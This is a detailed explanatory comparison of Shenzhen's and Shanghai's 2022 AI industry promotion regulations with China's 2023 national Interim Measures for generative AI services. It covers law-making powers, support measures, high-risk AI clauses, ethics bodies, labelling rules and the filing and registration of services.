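# Shenzhen's AI regulation compared with Shanghai's 2022 regulation and China's national generative AI measures

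## What are the three sets of rules, and what power does each body have to make them?

China has no comprehensive AI statute. Some of its AI rules come from central ministries and others from local legislatures. In autumn 2022, Shenzhen and Shanghai, two of its largest cities, passed the country's first local laws devoted to the AI industry, mainly to help it grow. Both laws were already in force when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By August 2023, China also had binding national rules, issued by the central regulator of online content, for chatbots, image generators and similar services open to the public.

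Shenzhen's law (the Shenzhen Regulations) is available in English as CSET's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), a Georgetown University research centre's translation that includes the city's official explanation of the text. Shanghai published its own English version of its law, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022) (the Shanghai Regulations). The national rules (the Interim Measures) are available as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an unofficial translation in a database of AI policy documents. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued them with six other central bodies.

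| | Shenzhen Regulations | Shanghai Regulations | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Standing committee of the city's people's congress (its legislature) | Standing committee of the city's people's congress | CAC and six other central bodies |
| Draft published | 14 July 2021 | By 2 September 2022 | 11 April 2023 |
| Adopted | 30 August 2022 | 22 September 2022 | 23 May 2023; issued 10 July |
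| In force | 1 November 2022 | 1 October 2022 | 15 August 2023 |
| Length | 73 articles | 72 articles | 24 articles |
| Kind of law | Special economic zone regulation | Local regulation | Departmental rules |

The first article of each text sets out its purpose. Shenzhen's aims are the "high-quality development" of the industry, the spread of AI through the economy and society, and orderly growth. Shanghai's are much the same, plus a "world-class cluster" of AI firms. The Interim Measures also aim for healthy development, but add national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. Both cities' regulations address national security only in later articles.

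### How each text came about

Shenzhen, a city in Guangdong province on the border with Hong Kong, started first and took the longest. Its congress announced on 29 June 2021 that the standing committee had received a draft, according to DataGuidance's *Shenzhen*, a notice from a legal information service. The draft was open for public comment from 14 to 30 July, according to China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The regulation was adopted thirteen months later.

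An earlier draft listed ethical risks, including the risk that an AI system's behaviour might exceed the range that people had set, understood and could control, according to a 2021 summary by DataGuidance. The final text omits this list, but it includes general principles, an ethics committee and a list of banned acts.

Shenzhen's political warrant for the regulation came from a reform plan covering 2020 to 2025, according to the city's explanation (CSET translation). The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council (China's cabinet) issued the plan in October 2020 and told the city to take the lead in emerging fields, including AI, self-driving vehicles and big data. Shenzhen's legislators took this as a call to use their special law-making power for trials in AI, and they noted that China had no national statute on the AI industry.

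Shanghai moved faster than Shenzhen. In February 2022, the city's justice bureau included an AI industry law in its plan for the year, according to Shanghai Daily's *上海发布2022年立法计划* (2022). A draft was out for comment by 2 September, according to MLex's *China's Shanghai issues draft measures for public consultation to boost AI industry* (2022). The standing committee passed the law on 22 September, and it took effect nine days later. Shanghai adopted its law after Shenzhen did, but Shanghai's took effect a month earlier because Shenzhen had left two months between adoption and entry into force.

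Press reports have described both cities' regulations as "first". Shenzhen Daily's *Sets of regulations take effect* (2022) called the Shenzhen Regulations the first special legislation of their kind in China. Xinhua's *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022) called Shanghai's the first at provincial level, and Wang's *Shanghai heads for AI high ground* (2022) called it the first "at provincial or municipality level". "Municipality" here means one of the four cities, including Shanghai, that answer directly to the central government and rank with provinces. Shenzhen is under Guangdong province. All three claims are therefore correct, since Shenzhen adopted its regulations first and Shanghai's was the first at provincial rank. Shanghai's was also the first to take effect.

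The national rules took much less time to make. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft on 11 April 2023 and approved the final text six weeks later, on 23 May. The order in the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the official Chinese text, names the six bodies that agreed to the rules: the National Development and Reform Commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security. Their heads signed on 10 July, and the rules were published on 13 July.

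The text became less strict between April and July. The final version covers only services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly leaves out research and internal company use, a change highlighted in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023). The CAC also dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and a requirement that providers have users register their real identities (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023).

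### Three definitions

Article 2 of the Shenzhen Regulations defines AI as the "simulation, extension, or expansion of human intelligence" by computers or computer-controlled equipment, through sensing the environment, acquiring knowledge, deduction and similar operations. The city's drafters drew on the State Council's 2017 AI development plan, a national guideline on AI ethics and security, and a Guangdong provincial plan. Their wordier 2021 draft referred to the "theories, methods, technologies, and applications" used to simulate intelligence.

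Shanghai's definition is closer to that abandoned draft than to Shenzhen's final text. It covers the theories, methods, technologies and application systems that use machines to simulate and extend human intelligence, and adds the goal of using knowledge "to obtain the best outcomes". Article 71 ties the term to technologies in the State Council's 2017 plan, such as machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision, biometric identification and virtual reality.

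Both cities also define the AI *industry*, which may be the more useful definition for a promotional law. According to Shenzhen's explanation, China had no unified statistical standard for the industry, so regions counted AI firms and their output differently. The two cities' definitions are similar and broad, covering hardware and software, systems and integration services, and the related industries that grow when other sectors adopt AI.

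Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines generative AI technology as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video. The measures apply to providers that offer services using this technology to the public in mainland China. A face-recognition camera counts as AI in both cities but falls outside the Interim Measures. A language model that a Shenzhen bank uses only among its own staff also falls outside them. A public chatbot run from Shenzhen is subject to both the Shenzhen regulation and the Interim Measures.

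### Who may make which kind of law

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the basic rules for each body's power to legislate. The article numbers below are from the March 2023 revision, which came after both city laws.

National laws rank just below the constitution, and only the National People's Congress (the national legislature) and its standing committee can pass them (Article 10). Article 11 reserves some subjects for national laws, including crimes and punishments, the basic tax system and the basic civil system. Administrative regulations, which the State Council makes (Article 72), rank next. Local regulations and departmental rules rank below both national laws and administrative regulations (Article 99).

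Ministries and other central agencies make departmental rules. Under Article 91, a department may not reduce people's rights or add to their obligations without a basis in a national law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. That helps to explain why the Interim Measures open by citing four national laws, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Under Article 92, when a matter falls within the remit of several departments, they must either ask the State Council for an administrative regulation or make a rule jointly. The Interim Measures carry seven signatures because the CAC and six other agencies made them jointly.

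Provinces, and cities of provincial rank such as Shanghai, make local regulations under Article 80. They may legislate to suit local conditions as long as they do not conflict with the constitution, national laws or administrative regulations. Under Article 82, they may also legislate on a subject before the state does, unless Article 11 reserves it. Shanghai used this power to regulate AI.

Shenzhen is a city below a province, so its ordinary power to make regulations is narrower than Shanghai's. Article 81 limits such cities to matters like urban and rural development, conservation, historic preservation and community-level governance, and the province must approve each regulation before it takes effect. A law for the AI industry would not fit easily into these categories.

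But Shenzhen also has a special economic zone, one of the areas the central government set aside for market reforms from 1980, and Article 84 lets the legislatures of such cities make regulations for their zones under a national authorisation. The published texts reflect this difference. A regulation on law-making by the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress (2001) includes a note of Guangdong's approval, while the AI regulation records only the city's own vote. The Chinese legal database that reproduces the AI regulation classifies it as a special economic zone regulation.

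The National People's Congress' *全国人民代表大会关于授权厦门市人民代表大会及其常务委员会和厦门市人民政府分别制定法规和规章在厦门经济特区实施的决定* (1994), the equivalent grant for the zone in Xiamen, requires that city to follow the constitution and the "basic principles" of national laws and administrative regulations. A legislature bound only by the principles may depart from the details. For example, if a State Council regulation required a separate permit for every test vehicle, a zone might let one permit cover a fleet. Under Article 101 of the Legislation Law, such an authorised adaptation prevails inside the zone.

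Shenzhen invoked this power in its AI law. Article 1 of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022) bases the law on the "basic principles" (基本原则) of national laws and administrative regulations. CSET's English translation omits the phrase "basic principles." Article 1 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022) bases Shanghai's regulation on the laws and administrative regulations themselves.

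Shenzhen invoked its power to depart from national rules but made little visible use of it. No clause of the Shenzhen Regulations names a national rule and sets it aside. Article 44, perhaps the boldest, lets firms try out low-risk products for which no national or local standard exists, so it doesn't override one. Other articles defer to national law. The duty to strip identifying details from personal data before passing it on applies "unless otherwise stipulated by laws and regulations" (Article 33), the city must set up its ethics committee in line with national provisions (Article 65), and punishment for the banned acts follows national statutes (Article 72). A zone regulation could in principle depart from a national rule without stating it, so this finding covers only express departures. Still, most of the Shenzhen Regulations look like something a province could have enacted under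 its ordinary power.

A city has reason to be careful with zone regulations, because it must explain any adaptation when it files one with the central authorities (Article 109), and the body that gave the authorisation may annul a regulation that exceeds it or withdraw the power (Article 108). Central agencies also intervene during drafting. The Shenzhen Municipal Bureau of Justice's *《深圳经济特区社会信用条例（征求意见稿）》各部门、各区以及公开征求意见采纳情况一览表*, a table of comments on a different Shenzhen bill, includes an example from 2021. The city's own cyberspace office objected to a clause on sending credit data across the border because cross-border data was a matter for the state. It added that similar wording had been removed from Shenzhen's draft data regulation after guidance from the CAC. The justice bureau rewrote the clause as a general promise of cooperation on credit.

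### Shanghai's second power, in Pudong

Shanghai has a power similar to Shenzhen's, but only for Pudong, the district that contains its financial centre. In April 2021 the party leadership and the State Council called for Shanghai to receive a power modelled on that of the special economic zones. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *浦东新区人大出台加强高水平改革开放法治保障决定* quotes the wording, under which regulations for Pudong must follow the "basic principles" of national law and may adapt laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules. The national legislature's standing committee authorised the power on 10 June 2021, which Shanghai Daily's *上海表决通过关于制定浦东新区法规的决定* (2021) described as unprecedented in the city. The 2023 revision wrote the power into Article 84, but Article 101, under which adaptations prevail, still mentions only special economic zones and not Pudong.

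Shanghai has used this power readily. By September 2024, it had passed 18 Pudong regulations in fields that include biomedicine and connected vehicles, 王 (2024) reported in the newspaper Wenhui Daily. Each is short and has a single purpose. All 18 have fewer than 40 articles, and 13 have fewer than 20, according to the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *用好中央立法授权 以高质量法治赋能高质量发展*.

The Shanghai Regulations apply to the whole city and rest on its ordinary provincial power, not its power to make Pudong regulations. Article 50 gives Pudong a special role, with trials in driverless vehicles, AI medical devices and drones, but those trials must follow existing national and city provisions. Shanghai would have to pass a separate Pudong regulation to loosen a national rule on AI, even inside Pudong.

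### Promotion laws from before ChatGPT

Both city texts have "promotion" (促进) in their titles, which marks a recognised type of Chinese statute. A promotion law mainly directs government to support an industry and places few enforceable duties on companies. It typically requires a city bureau to plan, fund or coordinate something, or "encourages" firms and universities to do it, and companies can't be fined for ignoring that encouragement. It can also set priorities and divide the work among departments. Both cities gave the lead to the industry and information technology bureau and a supporting role to the local cyberspace office.

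Yan Rui, legal affairs director of the Shanghai legislature's standing committee, told Wang that the law aimed to promote the industry, with the emphasis on innovation and "guidance for future development". Shenzhen's official explanation calls for "comprehensive promotion and reasonable and necessary regulation". Both regulations devote only a small share of their articles to governance. Shenzhen's governance chapter has 10 of its 73 articles, and Shanghai's chapter on governance and security has 7 of 72, though both chapters contain some real duties and prohibitions. By contrast, only two articles of the Interim Measures (5 and 6) offer encouragement, and the rest mostly cover what providers must do and how the authorities supervise them.

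Neither city's law uses the term "generative AI" (生成式人工智能). Shanghai's comes close in Article 55, which favours new ways of producing content on social platforms. The nearest legal term in both texts is "deep synthesis" (深度合成), the Chinese regulatory name for media that algorithms generate or alter, including deepfakes. Each law mentions it once, in a list of banned acts that forbids using deep synthesis for purposes that are already illegal (Article 72 in Shenzhen, Article 67 in Shanghai). The CAC later used the same concept in Article 12 of the Interim Measures, which requires providers to follow the national deep synthesis rules when labelling generated images and video.

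## How do the Shenzhen and Shanghai regulations differ?

The two cities help AI firms in much the same ways and differ mostly in the detail. Shanghai went further on public purchasing and on particular industries such as chips and robots, while Shenzhen used firmer wording on ethics and on explaining algorithms. Their plans for risky AI are similar, and both postponed the hardest part. The article numbers below follow CSET's translation of the Shenzhen Regulations and the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress's official English version of the Shanghai regulation.

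| | Shenzhen Regulations | Shanghai Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | City plans it; universities and firms share it (26-28, 34) | Public supply, with easy access for smaller firms (13-14) |
| Public data | Open platform and sharing rules (29-32) | Open list with regular updates (18) |
| Public bodies as buyers | Take the lead in using AI (38) | Take the lead in buying AI; may skip open tender with approval (46-47) |
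| Application scenarios | Published list of needs (43) | Published list and real test settings (48) |
| Funding | Investment funds, credit guarantees (19, 55) | Special funds, AI development fund (31, 33) |
| Special trials | Low-risk products without Chinese standards (44) | Pudong trials (50), sandbox (65) |
| High-risk AI | Advance assessment and risk warning (66) | List and compliance review (65) |
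| Minor violations | No clause | Possible no-penalty list (65) |
| Ethics body | Committee that may supervise firms (65) | Expert committee that guides and advises (66) |
| Explaining algorithms | Duty in some fields (71) | Encouragement (16) |
| Biometrics, workers | No separate clause | Separate clauses (68-69) |
| Penalties | Those in national law (72) | No penalty clause |

### Support for the industry

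AI models need large amounts of computing power, which small firms often can't afford. Under Article 13, Shanghai's departments must write procedures for supplying public computing power, may reward users with extra capacity, and must give small and medium-sized firms easy access. Shenzhen relies more on universities and companies, which Article 34 encourages to build computing facilities and open them up. The city itself plans the infrastructure and deals with problems over electricity, land and permits (Articles 26 and 27). No article requires Shenzhen to help small firms get access.

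Both cities promise to open government data to AI developers. Shenzhen must build a platform, a directory and rules for sharing. Shanghai must publish and update a list of open data, with public health and self-driving among the priorities. Article 18 of Shanghai's regulation also gives smaller firms and individual developers a claim to fair use.

The cities differ more on public purchasing. Under Article 38, Shenzhen's public bodies are to take the lead in using AI products, but the article doesn't change how they buy them. In Shanghai, the industry bureau draws up a list of demonstration applications, and government departments and state-owned enterprises must lead in putting it into practice (Article 46). Under Article 47, a government buyer may also, with approval, buy an innovative product without an open tender, even if the contract is large enough to require one. This could help a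 start-up that has a good product but no record of public contracts. It also reduces competition and makes it easier for officials to favour a local firm, and the approval is the only safeguard in Article 47.

The same article puts qualifying AI products in a city catalogue of recommended innovations. Shenzhen has since adopted a similar rule for small firms in another law, its revised regulation on small and medium-sized businesses. That regulation, in force since 1 November 2026, requires the city and its districts to list qualifying products in such a catalogue, according to 南方都市报's *力挺人工智能“一人公司”社区发展！深圳修法护航中小企业* (2026). It also gives small firms priority for AI tests and demonstrations when other conditions are equal.

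These tests take place in "application scenarios", a Chinese policy term for settings where AI might be useful, such as a clinic or a traffic control room. Both industry bureaus must regularly publish lists of scenarios and invite companies to propose solutions. Shanghai must also build real settings for testing those solutions (Article 48).

Shenzhen offers government investment funds and credit guarantees for start-ups. Unusually, Article 21 also lets several teams with clearly different technical approaches win initial approval for a research project, with later funding depending on their results. Shanghai favours products that are the first of their kind, including the first production run of an AI chip and the first version of a piece of software (Article 31). Neither regulation specifies funding amounts.

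Later plans set the amounts of support. In October 2026, for example, Shanghai's industry bureau offered up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for new forms of product development, including AI-driven design platforms, according to 每经网's *上海：鼓励研发设计企业深化人工智能技术应用* (2026). The current plan will therefore tell a company more about the support it can get than the regulation will.

### Provisions found in only one city

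Shenzhen's most distinctive clause is Article 44, which allows trials of low-risk products that have no Chinese standard yet, provided they meet an advanced international one. A maker of translation earphones, for example, would not have to wait for a national standard. The article excludes areas involving national security, the public interest or people's physical safety. The trials made the headline of Shenzhen Daily's 2022 report, *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services*.

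It's hard to tell how much Article 44 allows in practice. "Public interest" is a broad exception, and the article doesn't specify who decides whether a product is low-risk. The city's official explanation bases the trials on graded supervision, under which riskier AI faces stricter rules, but Shenzhen left the details to a later document.

Article 50 draws on Shenzhen's position next to Hong Kong. It supports AI research in Guangming Science City and in the Qianhai and Hetao zones, which are meant for cooperation with Hong Kong. These areas may try managing research in line with international practice and making it easier for international organisations to register. The aim is to attract people and projects from Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan and abroad.

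Shanghai has nothing like Shenzhen's Article 44, but its Articles 40 to 45 cover individual industries. City departments must promote chips based on "self-developed technology" in major projects such as computing infrastructure, which makes public computing centres customers for Chinese chip designers. The city also encourages robot leasing and standards that grade robots' intelligence. The regulation allows tests and demonstrations of self-driving vehicles on city roads and expressways, under detailed rules from the industry, transport and police departments. Other clauses cover drones, unmanned ships and AI medical devices. Shenzhen's regulation has no comparable set of clauses, perhaps partly because the city regulates connected vehicles in a separate law.

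Besides the Pudong trials, Article 50 of Shanghai's regulation calls on the district to explore ways to value computing power, AI models and data sets as assets. That could help a young company whose main asset is a good model borrow money, although the article goes no further than valuation.

### High-risk AI without a definition

Shenzhen and Shanghai treat low- and medium-risk AI almost identically. Providers disclose information in advance, and the authorities check afterwards. They differ on how they treat high-risk AI.

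Article 66 of the Shenzhen Regulations applies to AI applications, while Shanghai's Article 65 applies to products and services. Shenzhen's article calls for assessment before use and for risk warnings, and the city must consider the level of risk, the setting and how widely the effects reach. The same speech-recognition software could therefore be low-risk when it takes notes in a meeting and high-risk when it produces evidence for a court. Shanghai puts high-risk products and services on a list and subjects them to a compliance review, based on whether they are necessary, legitimate and controllable.

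Only Shenzhen's regulation provides for advance assessment of high-risk AI, although *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a report in the Chinese news weekly 瞭望, credits both cities with it. Shanghai's compliance review might include such an assessment, but the regulation doesn't require one.

Neither regulation defines "high-risk". Shenzhen's three factors have no thresholds or examples, and Shanghai's list is still empty. Both leave the procedure to the municipal government and set no deadline. A hospital that wants to use a diagnostic system can't tell from either text whether the system is high-risk, who must review it, or whether it can be used before the review ends.

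There is a case for leaving this open. A list written in the summer of 2022 would probably have barely covered chatbots, and a city government can change its own measures faster than a legislature can amend a regulation. Shenzhen's explanation also mentions keeping "sufficient flexibility and space for industrial development". But this flexibility is useful only once there are measures to adjust, and until then the high-risk clauses give companies very little to follow and officials very little to enforce.

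Article 65 also contains two lenient measures that Shenzhen's text lacks. One is a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Shanghai promises only to "explore" it. The other is a list of minor violations that would bring no administrative penalty. Officials would instead use criticism, guidance or a meeting with the company. Since the Shanghai Regulations contain no fines of their own, the list would have to concern penalties under other laws, and Article 65 allows it only "in accordance with the law". Shanghai can therefore be lenient about minor violations only within the discretion those laws give it.

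### Ethics bodies and the industry bureau

Both cities planned an ethics committee, but only Shenzhen's has a stated power to supervise companies. Shenzhen's committee is to draft ethical and security norms, study how data and algorithms affect rights and jobs, and publish guidelines. It may also "assess and supervise" whether the city's AI companies follow the norms (Article 65). Shanghai's committee of experts drafts guidelines, assesses risks in areas such as health and public security, and advises the government (Article 66). It can also encourage companies to set up their own ethics systems.

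Shenzhen's committee looks stronger on paper, but Article 65 gives its daily work to the industry bureau. The bureau also plans the industry's growth, pays for companies' technical upgrades (Article 41) and publicises the industry's achievements (Article 61). Because it also receives public reports about companies that break the law or the ethical norms (Article 70), it may have to handle complaints about firms it has subsidised.

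The objection is that a bureau whose success depends on a growing industry has a reason to treat that industry gently. Even without corruption, it could give a complaint less attention than a new industrial park, or write norms that every important local firm could easily meet.

One argument for the bureau is that it knows the companies and the technology, and a new regulator would take years to learn as much. It is also not the only supervisor. Article 6 gives the police, the market regulator and the local cyberspace office their own responsibilities, and national law governs punishment for the banned acts. If the bureau doesn't act on conduct that is already illegal, such as misuse of personal data, another agency can. These other supervisors help less with conduct that breaches only the city's ethical norms, where the committee and the bureau behind it are the main check. An independent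 chair or a duty to publish complaints would have strengthened that check with little extra burden.

Shanghai has a milder version of the same problem, because its industry bureau must both promote AI and explore a "negative checklist" of prohibited AI activities (Articles 6 and 9). The quoted term comes from a second English version, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022). But Article 66 doesn't put the ethics experts under the bureau, so they are more independent of it than Shenzhen's committee is of its own promoter, though they have less power over companies.

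### Duties and banned conduct

Shenzhen is stricter about explaining algorithms. Article 71 of its regulation requires anyone who provides AI for public decision-making, or for commercial fields that involve the public interest, to explain the algorithm in a way the public can easily understand. Article 16 of Shanghai's regulation only encourages the companies behind models that affect the public interest to explain the basic principle and purpose in plain terms and to send evaluation reports to the industry bureau.

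Shanghai's clause is softer than Shenzhen's but clearer about what an explanation should contain. Shenzhen's doesn't specify how much detail is enough or whether a person affected by a decision can ask for reasons. It also carries no penalty, because the penalty clause is in the next article and covers only that article's rules.

Shenzhen also requires developers and users of AI to assess the harm their products could do to national interests, public security, commercial order and personal rights (Article 72). This duty applies at every level of risk, so firms in Shenzhen must do some assessment even without the graded supervision measures. Shanghai has no equivalent duty for companies.

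Shenzhen and Shanghai ban much of the same conduct. Both forbid AI products that endanger national security, violate privacy or discriminate against users, and both forbid using algorithms for price discrimination and consumer fraud. Shanghai's ban on discrimination includes age and occupation, which Shenzhen's omits, while Shenzhen's includes nationality. Shanghai also bans using algorithms for monopoly or unfair competition, and Shenzhen also bans products that endanger physical or mental health.

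Shanghai also has separate rules for biometric identification and employment. Companies that provide biometric identification, such as face recognition, or technical support for it must have security safeguards and a system for managing their algorithms. The local cyberspace office supervises them (Article 68). Employers that use AI to help with hiring, promotion, job assignments or discipline must not set discriminatory conditions and must protect employees' lawful rights (Article 69). On employment, Shenzhen's regulation mainly calls for research. Its Article 67 requires "social experiments" on how AI changes incomes and employment. These may inform policy, but the article gives rejected job applicants no legal basis for a challenge.

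Both cities rely on other laws for punishment. Shenzhen's Article 72 refers to the Civil Code and to national laws on security, personal information and consumer protection. Shanghai's regulation has no penalty clause. A shopper in either city who pays more because an algorithm judged her willing to would need to seek a remedy under national law, and could cite the local ban as supporting evidence that the city considers the practice wrong.

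### What the cities had carried out by late 2026

Shenzhen's congress has inspected how well the city carries out its regulation. An official from the congress's planning and budget committee told 瞭望 that AI had produced clear results in government services, city management and the courts, but the article gives no figures. The inspectors also found that, to some extent, the city put more effort into publishing scenarios for using AI than into getting AI used in them. They recommended improvements, which the city adopted in later policies. The criticism is more persuasive than the praise because the congress passed the regulation and had reason to present it well.

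The risk clauses depend on rules and bodies that are harder to trace. By late 2026, no published version of Shenzhen's graded supervision measures was easy to find, nor was any record of either city's ethics body at work. The measures and ethics bodies may still exist, since a city can issue measures with little publicity or give an existing committee a new task.

It is also uncertain whether Shanghai has issued its procedure for high-risk products or a no-penalty list for AI, and whether Shenzhen's bureau publishes the yearly report that Article 62 requires on its AI industry plan. In July 2026, 看看新闻Knews' *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026) described Shanghai's high-risk list as something the 2022 regulation had proposed, and did not cite a published list. As an example of practical help, it described a compliance centre at Mosu Space, a Shanghai hub for companies that build large AI models.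 The centre advises firms on matters from data security to the national filing of algorithms.

Neither city appears to have amended its AI regulation. Shanghai's government website still carried the 2022 text in December 2024, as a copy from the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress shows. In July 2026, 新华每日电讯's *九年之约，上海“日新日异”迈向“AI之城* (2026) cited the regulation without mentioning any change. That month, a resolution by the city's Communist Party committee called for better AI evaluation, stronger safety supervision and better legal guarantees for innovation, but did not mention revising the regulation (第一财经, *十二届上海市委九次全会决议*, 2026). Shenzhen's legislature does update related laws, and amended its regulation on connected vehicles in May 2026, according to the city's official gazette, 深圳市人民政府公报 (2026).

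Shanghai's AI industry was worth 134 billion yuan in 2018, 380 billion in 2022 and more than 637 billion (about $91 billion) in 2025, according to 新华每日电讯. It grew about 30% a year in the four years before the regulation and 19% a year in the three years after it. These figures do not show that the regulation caused either the growth or the slowdown. The 2025 total covers 394 larger firms, and the earlier totals may have been counted differently.

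The timing of Shanghai's growth doesn't suggest that the regulation caused it either. The industry grew by 39.5% in 2025, so if the figures are comparable, about 70% of the increase since 2022 came in that year. Growth in the first half of 2026 was 21.8%, according to 人民网's *简报丨上海人工智能产业上半年增速达21.8%* (2026). In Shenzhen, Shenzhen Daily counted more than 1,300 AI-related companies in September 2022, just before the city's regulation took effect. Any later rise in that number would also be hard to attribute to the regulation, since national policy and the worldwide boom in large AI models would have helped both cities with or without a local law.

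## What do the national generative AI measures require, and which rules prevail in a conflict?

The Interim Measures apply once a generative AI product reaches the public, a step that neither city's regulation controls. They impose duties on "providers", which under Article 22 include companies that offer a model through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use the model). Article 2 exempts research and internal use. The Measures also cover foreign services offered to mainland users. If one of these services breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to have other agencies act against it by technical means, which in practice means blocking it.

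### What providers must do

Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of civic and political virtues. They must not generate content that national law already bans, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, obscenity and harmful falsehoods. It also requires providers to guard against discrimination when they choose training data and design algorithms.

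Article 9 gives the provider the legal responsibility of a producer of online content, so it can't easily blame the model for a banned sentence that nobody at the company wrote. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal output to stop generating and spreading it, remove it, correct the model (by further training, for instance) and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law with the service, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the case.

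Article 7 covers training. Data and any underlying model must come from lawful sources, the training must not infringe intellectual property, and personal information needs consent or another legal basis. This article reaches back into work that Article 2 seems to exempt. A company can train a model in private without being a provider, but once it opens the service it may have to account for data it collected a year earlier. Article 19 lets inspectors ask about the source, size and type of the training data, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. (AGORA's translation has "models" where the Chinese text has 规模, "size".)

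The Measures contain no fines of their own. Article 21 refers first to the penalties in national laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

The April 2023 draft was stricter on providers than the final measures. It would have required them to retrain their models within three months of discovering unlawful content, according to *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025). It also required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. The final text requires providers to take "effective measures" to make output more accurate, and Article 14 sets no retraining deadline. Zou and Zhang see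 a shift in emphasis from security towards development, and cite the legal scholar Wang Liming's view that falling behind in technology is China's greatest danger.

As part of the same shift, Articles 5 and 6 encourage home-grown chips and algorithms, shared computing power, public platforms for training data and new uses of generative AI. But they provide no funding and don't assign the work to any department, so a company looking for practical help still has to go to its city government.

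### Changes since 2023

In March 2025, the CAC and three other agencies issued more detailed rules for labelling under Article 12, and these took effect on 1 September that year. They require both a label that users can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture, and a label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms that carry the content must check the metadata and tell viewers when a post is AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the platform detects signs of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI content.

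A provider may give a user a file without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep a record for at least six months. Local offices restate the labelling duty when they approve a service. For example, 东方财富网's *上海：新增5款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports that Shanghai's cyberspace office told companies to show their approval number and label their output. In February 2026 the cyberspace authorities cracked down on false content without AI labels, according to the law firm 植德's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

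The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the maximum fine for failing to deal with banned content from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) where the consequences are especially serious. Article 21 of the Measures relies on this law for penalties, so the Measures became stricter without any change to their text. The amendment also added the law's first article on AI, which sets out a policy of state support for research, training data and computing power, alongside ethics rules and risk monitoring, but creates no licensing system.

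The CAC has continued to write separate rules for particular kinds of service. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) traces the series from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to "human-like interactive services", such as AI companions, in 2026. This lets regulators act quickly, but a companion app that generates pictures now has to follow several sets of rules.

### Filing and registration

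Article 17 has the greatest effect on when a product can launch. Under it, providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. A 2018 CAC rule lists forums, chat groups and live streaming as examples of such services, and also includes any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or could move people to act.

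The CAC has developed a separate filing for the generative AI service itself from this article. A company applies through its provincial cyberspace office, submitting a security assessment, its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The office checks the application and tests the service, and the CAC makes the final decision.

The national cybersecurity standards committee published the main technical criteria in February 2024. Under these criteria, companies should not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. Testers then ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The limit on refusals prevents a company from passing with a chatbot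 that avoids every political or historical topic. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

"Filing" therefore involves much more than notifying the regulator, and for a public chatbot it works much like a licence. It may be called "filing" because China's Administrative Licensing Law doesn't allow departmental rules to create a new licence.

Registration is the lighter procedure, for applications that call a model someone else has already filed. It does not appear in the Interim Measures. According to the latest notice from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), local cyberspace offices handle registration themselves. Live applications must show which model they use and its filing or approval number.

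Both lists are growing quickly, registrations faster than filings. At the end of 2025 China had 748 filed services and 435 registered ones, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Ten months later filings had risen by two thirds and registrations had more than doubled. The table gives the latest counts. The Shanghai counts come from 东方财富网's *上海市新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) and 第一财经's *上海市新增14款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The counts for Guangdong, Shenzhen's province, come from 第一财经's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) and 每日经济新闻's *广东省新增7款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

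| | Filed services | Registered services |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,245 (31 October 2026) | 955 (31 October 2026) |
| Shanghai | 213 (11 November 2026) | 278 (26 November 2026) |
| Guangdong | 266 (24 November 2026) | 108 (20 October 2026) |

Shanghai had 196 registered services on 30 June, 新华每日电讯 reported, so it added 82 in the next five months. It has more registered services than filed ones, whereas Guangdong has more filed ones. Shanghai's companies may build on other firms' models more often, or its office may have been more active in registering such services.

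Shenzhen accounted for 64 of Guangdong's 195 filings in September 2026 and Guangzhou, the provincial capital, for 114, according to 南都大数据研究院's *195款备案大模型，藏着广东“AI生态雨林密码* (2026). Guangzhou's own AI regulation was still a draft that August, so a city can have many filings without a local AI law.

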